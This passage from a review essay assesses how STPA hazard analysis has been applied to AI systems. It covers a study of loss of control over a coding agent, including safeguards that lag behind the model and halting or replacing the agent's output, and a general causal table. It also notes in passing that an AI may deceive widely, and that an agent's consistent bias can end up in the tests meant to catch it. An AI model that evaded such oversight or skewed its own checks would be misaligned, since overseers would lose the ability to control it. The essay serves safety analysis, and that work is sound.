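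The entry about tasks beyond the validated profile has a similar problem, because people constantly give a general coding agent new kinds of work. Its constraint requires the company to define explicit limits for the profile and enforce them. In most earlier studies, the analysts narrowed the system to one use beforehand. This analysis leaves the narrowing to the company and does not specify how narrow the profile should be.

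### Safeguards that do not match the model

Carlucci and colleagues illustrate their method with the hazard of a mismatch between model and safeguards. They write constraints that prevent a hazard or respond to it, and also constraints they call "informal", which apply after losses have occurred.

| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times |
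| Detect and correct | If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover |
| Recover | If losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit everything it did during the mismatch, repair the harm, and keep the model halted until someone has validated the safeguards against the capability it showed |

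The hazard lies in the relation between two parts of the company, and neither part has to be faulty. Suppose a company has tested its review process on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, then gives its staff a new model that can do a day's work without stopping. The review process is unchanged and the model may work perfectly, but the company has been in a hazardous state since the upgrade. Analysing either the model or the review process alone would not have revealed the hazard.

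The relation also implies two remedies. The company can strengthen the safeguards, or it can restrict the new model to shorter or less sensitive tasks until the safeguards are strong enough. It can restrict the model even when nobody understands why it is better.

Read literally, this hazard also covers safeguards that are too strict, since they do not match the model either. The first constraint rules out that reading by accepting safeguards that exceed the model's capabilities, but the study's later steps seem to follow it when linking unsafe control actions to hazards. They link 18 of the 22 unsafe control actions to this hazard, and in half of those 18, someone interferes with the agent needlessly or too early, or the agent leaves necessary work undone. A hazard linked to almost every unsafe control action does little to direct a search. "Safeguards are weaker than the model requires"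 would be clearer, with a separate hazard for safeguards that block legitimate work if the stakeholders care about that.

Checking whether safeguards "match" capabilities also requires a scale. The drone study could compare a measured distance with a minimum distance because both are in metres, but capabilities and safeguards have no common unit, and the paper does not propose one. "Actual capabilities" are also hard to establish, since a company knows only what its tests and experience have shown. The recovery constraint is better on this point because it refers to the capability that the model demonstrated. An auditor could use company records to check a constraint that no new version of a model works on company systems until the company has tested its safeguards with that version, though this constraint would not specify how thorough the tests must be.

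It is also unclear who has to obey these constraints. The study lists seven control actions. The engineer can stop the agent, give it instructions or change its permissions. The oversight function can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. The agent can write code and run commands. The list does not include upgrading the model or resetting the safeguards, though these are the decisions that most obviously create or remove the mismatch.

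One of the paper's companion methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, comes closer to them. It checks whether the written plan for a system is complete and consistent. The researchers report that public documents name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce its use. However, their own table makes the same executive responsible for decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, and they add that a role missing from public documents may exist inside a company. Still, restricting the model is one of the two remedies in the second constraint, and someone needs the authority to do it. If the STPA diagram had included the decision to deploy a model, step three would have led the researchers to ask who has that authority.

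The team had no operating data and does not claim that any of these hazards has occurred at a real company. It says other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents. The researchers found public information more adequate than they had feared, which is believable for losses and hazards this general. They recommend that individual developers substitute their own controls and records.

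### A table with the hazard left blank

Six months earlier, Fillingham had also worked on a more general paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). It was meant to give AI safety researchers and engineers a common way to describe how control is lost. Following STAMP, it defines loss of control more broadly than the later paper does, as any case in which a system operates outside its safety constraints.

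They also record a disagreement about how a hazard analysis should classify loss of control of an AI. Some writers regard it as a harm in itself, but more see it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state but also include loss of control over the codebase in their list of losses, which the handbook permits. One effect is that the analysis can stop at the company's own systems without covering the consequences for anyone else.

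Barrett and colleagues' main result is a table of causal factors for one simple control loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI. Each row gives the phase of the system's life, the hazard, the control action, the type of loss scenario, the cause, and the characteristic of AI underlying the cause. For example, one row lists inadequate or missing constraints from regulators, and the underlying characteristic is that AI develops faster than regulation.

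People responsible for a particular system would read the table from the hazard back to its causes, as the STPA literature recommends. Barrett and colleagues also suggest reading it from a characteristic of AI to its effects, and expect this to interest people who work on regulation.

The table is not tied to any task because its hazard entry is always "System safety constraint X not met", with X left for the analyst to fill in. Barrett and colleagues expect anyone analysing a particular system to do steps one and two of STPA in the usual way, then consult the table in steps three and four for ideas about causes. They say that the general table does not identify hazards for any particular system.

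This division of work is sensible. A regulator that falls behind the technology can cause trouble for both a medical device and a chatbot, but the states to prevent are different for each. The table is general because it leaves out the part of STPA that the other studies had to narrow, so nobody can use it to judge whether a given AI system is hazardous until someone has defined X.

Some of the causes are more specific to AI than others. Several rows give "human error", or a near equivalent, as the key characteristic of AI behind the problem, though it would apply equally to a system without AI. The researchers call the table preliminary and do not claim that it is exhaustive or better than one based on another method.

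### Monitoring chats for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on a hypothetical case. A national intelligence agency has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of terrorist intentions. An AI agent reads the conversations and flags any in which someone is planning a bombing, and a human intelligence agent receives the flags. The agency counts both as part of the controlled process. Other staff are the controllers. They examine samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the AI, change the terms it looks for or add a further check before anyone acts on a flag.

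The section on system boundaries describes these parts but not what lies outside them. The paper's general scope partly fills this gap by excluding the managers and regulators above the controllers and any other systems the AI might interact with. The analysis therefore does not cover whoever decides whose chats the agency may read.

The case has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. The loss falls on members of the public, who are outside the agency just as they would be outside an AI company. Barrett and colleagues do not assign the loss to a higher-level stakeholder, and their general description of STPA allows losses as large as economic collapse or human extinction. Their case shows that an analysis limited to one organisation can still count harm to outsiders. Including that harm was easier for them than for Carlucci and colleagues,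 who took the viewpoint of a company's executives, because the agency's purpose is to protect the public.

Both entries could be better. "Crowded area" leaves out a bomb in someone's home. "Unidentified bombing threat" describes the world as much as the system, because it includes a person who plans an attack outside the monitored groups, whom the system could not detect. A hazard the agency could control would be "a plan for a bombing appears in a monitored chat and no officer learns of it within a set number of hours".

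The single hazard is also one-sided. Inverting it gives a constraint that the agency must identify every threat, which an AI could satisfy by flagging every conversation. The list of losses omits the harm to someone arrested over a joke and the loss of privacy for group members who have done nothing, although the case's stated goals include keeping false positives within design limits and one row of its results mentions people affected by false alarms. Jatho and colleagues had already listed wrongful arrest and loss of privacy for face recognition, so such losses were not hard to foresee.

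The results table uses different terms from those at the start of the case. The loss becomes "severe injury and loss of life", and the hazards become constraints. One is a constraint on "appropriately flagging conversations", with a note that the system does not meet it. Another is given only as "constraint on executing the right control action", which does not specify the system's state. No row refers to the unidentified threat by name, so readers have to guess how each cause would lead to it.

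Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many rows of the general table fitted the case. This is weak evidence that the framework is useful, because they built the table, invented the case and did the analysis themselves, and did not compare their analysis with one done without the table.

### What the framework does not try to answer

Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. An analyst can record mismatched goals as a cause, but the framework does not explain how to prevent them. It is also not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, because it assumes that such systems exist and focuses on how to control them.

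They leave open whether the framework could apply to artificial general intelligence, or to systems far beyond human ability, noting that there can be no evidence yet. To the objection that an uncontrollable system would have no effective control structure to draw, they reply that trying to draw one could still help designers see this and conclude that they should not build the system. This reply fits poorly with the earlier disclaimer, since it uses the framework to help answer the question they had set aside. It is still a reasonable use of STPA, because an analyst who cannot find any controller able to enforce a constraint has learned something important before the system exists.

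The simple loop also excludes many arrangements that are already in use, such as several AI agents working together, systems that change their own training, AI that helps the human controller, and AI that is itself the controller. The coding agent in the 2026 study is both a controller and a controlled process, so the table covers only the people supervising it. The table also covers only the operating phase, not design or development.

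Barrett and colleagues' own table omits the development phase, but they point to an essay that covers it, Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (2025), about what safety-critical industries can teach AI developers. They cite it as a demonstration of STPA during AI development and as an example of the detailed control models, with many loops, that practitioners may build. They do not report its losses or hazards, so the citation is evidence that someone has applied STPA to AI development, but not of how well the essay's hazards would pass the handbook's tests.

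## What the studies share, and whether any analysed an open-ended assistant

Fourteen published analyses describe losses or hazards in enough detail to compare. The table gives one example of each, along with what the analysts decided before they began and how they handled a model whose reasoning they could not read.

| Study and system | Boundary | One loss | One hazard | Fixed beforehand | Response to opacity |
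|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*: emergency brake | Car, plus development of the braking agent | Human injury | None listed separately | Task | Describes what each network layer does |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues: delivery drone | Simulated drone in flight | Death or injury | Drone too close to an obstacle | Task and setting | Disturbs the surroundings and watches |
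| Kou and colleagues: highway driving | Five stages, from gathering information to deployment | Injury | Car too close to other road users | Task and setting | Diagrams the model's modules; adds monitors |
| Jatho and colleagues: prescription score, face recognition | Model, its developers and the people who act on it | Loss of justice | Investigator trusts a match too much | Task and users | Treats developers as controllers |
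| Rismani and colleagues: text-to-image demo | Three stages, ending with one filmmaker | Loss of creativity | Image does not match the prompt | Task and users | Looks at people and process |
| *From Silos to Systems*: sepsis alert, insulin, storyboards | Three for each system | Infant's death or injury | Clinician misdiagnoses the patient | Task, users and setting | Looks at people and process; lists opacity as a hazard |
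| Hagiwara and colleagues: diagnosis software | Clinician, software and explanations | Harm to the patient | Clinician relies too heavily on the software | Task and users | Compares several explanations |
| Crombie and Byrne: screening of weekly reports | Software and the offices around it | Company misses a shared risk | Managers leave out bad news | Task and setting | Sets required error rates |
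| Schulker: questions about military orders | Software and its overseers | Plan based on faulty information | Wrong answer | Task, users and documents | Tests each component |
| Charnetzki and Pomales: retrieval systems as a class | Query, output and the person who acts | None listed | Nobody notices a poor output | Type of software | Tests at four levels |
| Doshi and colleagues: calendar agent | Agent and its tools | Private information leaks | Email reveals an event to someone not invited | Task | Checks tool calls outside the model |
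| Tetteh and colleagues: tool that writes hazard analyses | Model, checks, gate and engineer | 13 in the detailed version | Model call leaves no record | Task | Logs and checks around the model |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*: coding agent | The developer's organisation | Loss of control over the codebase | Safeguards do not match the model | Users, setting and threat | Looks at permissions and oversight |
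| Barrett and colleagues: general control loop | People controlling a system that contains AI | Bomb explodes in a crowd (example only) | "System safety constraint X not met" | Nothing, until the example | Lists opacity as a cause |

In 11 of the 14 studies, the analysts knew the system's job before they wrote any hazards. Most had no choice to make because their system did only one thing, such as emergency braking. The teams that studied text-to-image tools had to pick one of the product's many uses, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately limited their method to agents with one task. The literature therefore contains little about how to choose which use to analyse or what to do about the uses left out.

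The studies draw their system boundaries very differently, but most draw them around the people who can change something. For vehicles the boundary often includes training, for medical and police software it includes the people who read the output, and for the coding agent it includes the whole company. The studies also differ in how easily their hazards can be checked. The vehicle studies can state a hazard as a distance. Most of the others describe a bad output, a person's misplaced trust or a missing check, and few attach a number to it. Among the software studies, Doshi and colleagues came closest to a hazard that is easy to check, because a program can look up who received an invitation.

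### Six responses to a model nobody can read

The responses to opacity fall into six groups, and each one needs something different in order to work.

| Response | Who used it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the inside | Qi's team for the emergency brake; Kou and colleagues | A network whose parts have known jobs |
| Probe from outside | Senczyszyn and colleagues; Schulker; Charnetzki and Pomales | Conditions to test, and a way to score the result |
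| Explain the outputs | Hagiwara and colleagues | Explanations that reflect the model's real reasons, and a reader who can judge them |
| Check the outputs | Doshi and colleagues; Tetteh and colleagues | A rule that software can apply to each output |
| Move the boundary to people and process | Jatho and colleagues; both text-to-image studies; the coding-agent study | Somebody with authority over data, permissions or release |
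| Name opacity itself | *From Silos to Systems*, as a hazard; Barrett and colleagues, as a cause | A version of it that somebody can prevent |

An open-ended assistant lacks much of what these responses depend on. Senczyszyn and colleagues could test their drone against wind and trees because they knew it would fly through a forest. Nobody can draw up a similar grid of test conditions for a system that may be asked about anything. No single idea plays the role for answers about tax, history and medicine that the invitation played for the calendar agent. Explanations help readers who know enough to find fault with them, but many people ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

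Moving the system boundary still works however many uses an assistant has, because particular people choose its training data, decide when to release it and can withdraw it. The coding-agent study, which comes closest to analysing an open-ended system, relies almost entirely on this approach and so covers little of what the agent writes.

Moving the boundary does not make the model interpretable either. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue in *From Silos to Systems* that an analyst can trace a harmful misdiagnosis back through the control structure and find whether the fault lay in data collection, the model or the physician's use of the alert. That is plausible for their sepsis alert, whose weights anyone can inspect. With an opaque model, an analyst would mostly blame the training by process of elimination. The three also suggest recording a change in a model's learned representation as a change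 in a controller's process model. An analyst can include that process model in the diagram but cannot describe its contents. Developers told the same team that they could see little of those representations.

Treating opacity as a cause seems more useful than treating it as a hazard. In Barrett and colleagues' chat-monitoring example, staff add a keyword to the AI's standing instructions. The AI then flags far too many conversations, or changes its whole approach and becomes less accurate. The staff could not have predicted this because the model's internal workings are too complex to follow. Here opacity explains why a reasonable action had a bad result, as a loss scenario in step four should. Treating it as a cause also suggests a remedy that doesn't require understanding the network. The agency can run every change to the instructions on a fixed set of old conversations before using it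 on new ones.

Barrett and colleagues add that STPA has handled cases where a person controls something more capable than themselves, as a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands. They concede that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it can deceive. The analogy also omits the contracts and reputations that help control an executive's staff.

### No open-ended assistant among them

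None of the 14 analyses defines losses and hazards for an open-ended assistant (one that will answer any request from anyone) without first fixing a task, a user group, a setting or a threat. Searches of a large preprint archive for STPA studies of chatbots, ChatGPT and other conversational assistants also found no such analysis. The searches did not cover companion chatbots, medical databases or the wider web, so they could easily have missed one in a thesis, conference slides or a company's internal documents.

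General chat assistants appear in the STPA literature as tools for doing the analysis, not as the systems analysed. In the simplest arrangement that Qi and colleagues tried, human experts gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the system and the method, and accepted its answer. Asked how to use STPA on emergency braking, ChatGPT listed six steps, starting with the system boundary and the top-level hazards, but omitted losses, on which every later step of STPA depends. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber had a person question ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system and rated the usefulness of its replies.

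Both studies measured how well the assistant did the job. Neither treated it as a system with losses of its own, though an engineer who accepted that six-step list could miss a hazard in a real car. Tetteh and colleagues did apply STPA to their own analysis tool. That tool is open-ended in one respect, since an engineer may describe any system to it, but its task never changes. Tetteh and colleagues attribute the hazards they stress to the tool built around the model, not to any one model.

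Disagreement about what counts as harm may explain the absence of an STPA study of an open-ended assistant. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. People disagree about many harms from AI, and analysts of an open-ended assistant would face all those disagreements at once in STPA's first step, when they define losses and hazards.

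### The nearest candidates

Charnetzki and Pomales's six scenarios look the most reusable, but they depend on questions that must be answered for each application, and the provider of a public assistant would need one set of answers for all its users. The system is meant for the public, and users will ask about sensitive topics. How users will judge quality varies, because they can test some answers, such as code a programmer can run, but not others, such as a dose given to a parent. Nearly every scenario would therefore be rated high risk, and the ratings would no longer help anyone set priorities.

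The coding-agent study is the strongest candidate for an analysis of an open-ended assistant. It has losses, hazards, constraints, a control structure and a table of unsafe control actions, and its agent may receive almost any programming job. But Carlucci and colleagues fixed the users (the company's engineers), the setting (the company's own systems) and the threat (loss of control). Two of the unsafe control actions in step three also assume that the engineer narrows the agent's work to one specified task at a time. In one, the engineer gives no correction when the model "is not completing task as specified". In the other, the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its assigned task.

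A person who types a question into a chatbot also assigns a task, but the specification may be a single line, and the person often can't tell whether the answer meets it. The company can review code before accepting it and undo changes afterwards, but a chatbot's provider has no comparable control over what people do with its answers.

The general control loop is open-ended only because it does not specify a hazard. Barrett and colleagues say they are not applying STPA when they use the loop to organise discussion of loss of control. They propose that the AI safety community collect tables of causes for other common control arrangements. This might well save work, but the tables would not include a hazard for a chat assistant.

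In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius narrows the analysis in another way. He advises AI companies without a structured method to try STPA first "in a narrow context", with one or two people covering the hazards associated with a single threat. If the analysis finds new risks, the companies should devise mitigations and repeat the STPA to check whether the mitigations work. He expects parts of the first analysis to be reusable in later ones. He recommends starting small to learn how many resources the method takes and what benefits it brings, and does not claim that hazards are meaningless without a narrow context.

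Limiting the analysis to one threat suits an open-ended assistant better than limiting it to one task, because it doesn't restrict who uses the assistant or what they ask. For example, an analyst could study only how someone might die after following the assistant's advice, on any subject. How well this works depends on whether a hazard can be defined without a context of use.

### Whether the analyst has to narrow first

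One reason to narrow an analysis is that hazards depend on how a system is used and designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed one output of the image platform because they could not judge its hazards across every use. Barrett and colleagues write that the nature of the hazards depends on the control structure and details of the design.

Leveson and Thomas's handbook predates ChatGPT by more than four years, but one of its examples supports this side. A rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Such movement can mean that a thief is towing the car, but it also happens to every car parked on a ferry. The device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, so nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, although no part of any car had failed. Someone analysing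 the device had to think of ferries to see the danger, and for an assistant that answers anything, the list of settings to consider has no obvious end.

The opposing argument is that a provider runs one service, whatever people do with it, and can specify which states that service must not enter. The handbook also has an example that fits this view. If every airline could fly any route at any time, too many aircraft might try to land at the same airport at once, so air traffic control manages the airspace as a whole. The constraint that aircraft stay a minimum distance apart applies to both holiday and cargo flights, and writing it didn't require a list of the purposes of flying.

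Providers of AI services likewise control features common to every conversation, including the model version, the records they keep, the tools the assistant may use and how it is switched off. The hazards that Tetteh and colleagues and Carlucci and colleagues found in logging, versions, permissions and safeguards mostly concern these shared features. Leveson also recommends beginning STPA at the concept stage and refining it as the design develops, which would let a provider define broad hazards for the service and leave the detail to each application.

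The airspace example works because controllers can measure the distance between flights, and that distance matters in the same way to every flight. An assistant's answers share no such quantity. A wrong date in a history essay and a wrong figure in a prescription may both be one digit out, but the second can do more harm. So the opposing case is convincing for hazards in how a provider runs its service, but much less so for hazards in what the assistant tells people. To define those, the analyst must specify at least a type of request, though not necessarily a separate product built around it.

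### A question about a drug dose

Suppose a parent asks an open-ended assistant how many millilitres of a liquid painkiller to give a feverish child. The assistant gives the right volume for the usual strength, but the parent's bottle is twice as strong, so the child receives double the intended dose. The loss is death or serious injury from a wrong dose. An analyst could write the hazard at several levels, and the results of the handbook's three tests differ for each wording.

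| Level | Hazard | State of the whole system? | Loss in some worst case? | Can the service prevent it and still do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model states a wrong dose | No | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Application | A carer receives from the service a dose above the labelled maximum for that patient and that product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service, worded by content | The service gives instructions that could kill someone who follows them | Yes | Yes | No |
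| Service, worded by process | The service answers dose questions although nobody has tested such answers against product labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The component wording describes one part's output and misses this case. The model's figure was correct for the bottle most people have, so it did not state a wrong dose. A developer who tested the model on textbook questions would find nothing wrong.

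The application wording does cover the case, because it compares the dose with the product in the parent's hand. The bottle and the child belong to the environment, like the wind in the handbook's example of a toxic release, but the service controls which figure it sends and what it asks first. A designer can build the resulting constraint, such as requiring the patient's weight and the strength printed on the label before the service gives any volume. That constraint makes sense only once somebody has decided that the service gives doses. It also needs a companion hazard for the carer who urgently needs a dose and is refused, just as a hospital pump can harm a patient by giving too little painkiller as well as too much.

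Defining the service hazard by the content of the assistant's answers makes it too broad, because even correct answers can lead to a loss in the worst case. Correct instructions for changing a car wheel could kill someone on a soft verge, and a correct dose could kill a child with an unknown allergy. An assistant that never gave such instructions would hardly answer anything practical, so the hazard resembles the handbook's "aircraft in flight", a condition the system needs to do its job. Adding "without adequate safeguards" would not help, since "adequate" is ambiguous in the same way as "unsafe", which the handbook rules out.

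The process wording passes all three tests, and an auditor could check it by asking for the test results. But because it mentions dose questions, the analyst has still narrowed the scope to one type of request within the service. The provider then has to recognise such requests, and "How many teaspoons are in 15 millilitres?" may come from someone following a recipe or measuring medicine. The provider also has to decide how good the results must be, because, as with face recognition, even 99.9% accuracy leaves many errors when a service has many users.

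One hazard in the coding-agent study is that the AI receives a problem beyond its "validated operational profile". Carlucci and colleagues require the company to define and enforce that profile. If the AI is already working outside it, the company must detect this and either halt the task or continue under closer oversight. If losses have followed, the company must quarantine everything the AI produced outside the profile, redo or check that work independently, and revise the profile.

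For an assistant offered as able to answer anything, this hazard can lose its meaning in two ways. If the provider counts every request as within the profile, no dose question can fall outside it and the hazard never occurs. If the provider counts only what it has validated, and it has validated nothing in particular, every request falls outside the profile and the service is in a hazardous state whenever it is running. Either way, the hazard doesn't distinguish the parent's question from any other. The provider can't readily borrow a profile, because Carlucci and colleagues report that no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists yet.

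A provider could write its own profile, listing the types of request it has tested and what the assistant should do with the rest. This would give the hazard a definite meaning, and the provider would have narrowed the scope as the analysts in the earlier studies did themselves. The constraint about recovery would still fit badly, because a company can quarantine code but cannot take back a dose figure that a parent has already read. For dose questions, nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the answer.

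The causes in this example generalise better than the hazard. The parent decides how much medicine to give, and the parent's process model includes the false belief that the answer fits this bottle. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe that kind of mismatch as typical when people use AI tools without training and don't know what the tools are good at. An even closer match appears in the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, whose general loss scenarios include information that was accurate in its original context but does not apply to the present one. They wrote the scenarios with software engineers in mind, but this one fits the case of a sick child unchanged. This difference between causes and hazards may explain why Barrett and colleagues could build a general table of causes but had to leave the hazard as X.

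### How far the lists depend on the analyst

Another analyst might have written the dose hazards differently, and the published lists probably reflect their authors' choices as well as their systems. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that choosing losses, drawing a boundary and deciding what counts as a controller all require interpretation. They write that the methods they use are designed to let others audit those judgements, not to remove them, and they present their findings as one defensible application of each method. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon warn that an analyst who may include social causes may also leave them out. They recommend that several analysts, chosen for their differences, work on the same system and compare their lists. They add that making the list of losses an explicit first step does not force anyone to be thorough, but it lets other people see an omission and object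 to it.

None of the published studies measured how much independent analysts differ, so the evidence is indirect. Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control papers, yet the bomb-threat example lists deaths among the public as its loss, while the coding-agent analysis lists only losses to the company. Rismani led both analyses of storyboarding, which used the same six losses, but the first linked the hazard of a misleading video to four losses and the second linked it to two. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the analyst from the effects of purpose and date, but they show that the lists can change even when one analyst stays the same.

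The choice of method also affects which problems a study finds. Carlucci and colleagues examined their coding agent with both STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. With STPA, they focused on oversight staff who stop the agent too late. With the other method, they found a slower problem in which the agent's code and tests become part of the codebase, and the agent and its reviewers then treat that codebase as the norm, so any consistent bias in the agent's work ends up in the tests meant to catch it. They dropped one pattern, in which information leaks out through the side effects of the agent's work, because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. A team that assumed weaker safeguards might have kept it.

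In the coding-agent study, a language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, which the team verified, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into a much shorter general list. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this can skew which scenarios receive attention. Two teams using the same model could produce very similar lists that miss the same scenarios, and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

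A fair comparison between teams should look at their constraints as well as their hazards. For the prescription score, one team might write three overlapping hazards about patients refused treatment where another wrote one. This difference would matter little if both teams ended up requiring the same appeal process, but a great deal if only one of them thought of the patient who turns to illegal drugs. Mylius recommends that AI developers describe their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks, which would at least show outsiders how a company arrived at its list.

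Analysts of an open-ended product influence the analysis before they define any losses, because they choose which use to examine, as the 2023 team did with its filmmaker. They could record the uses they considered and rejected, just as the handbook asks them to record the losses that stakeholders decide to leave out.
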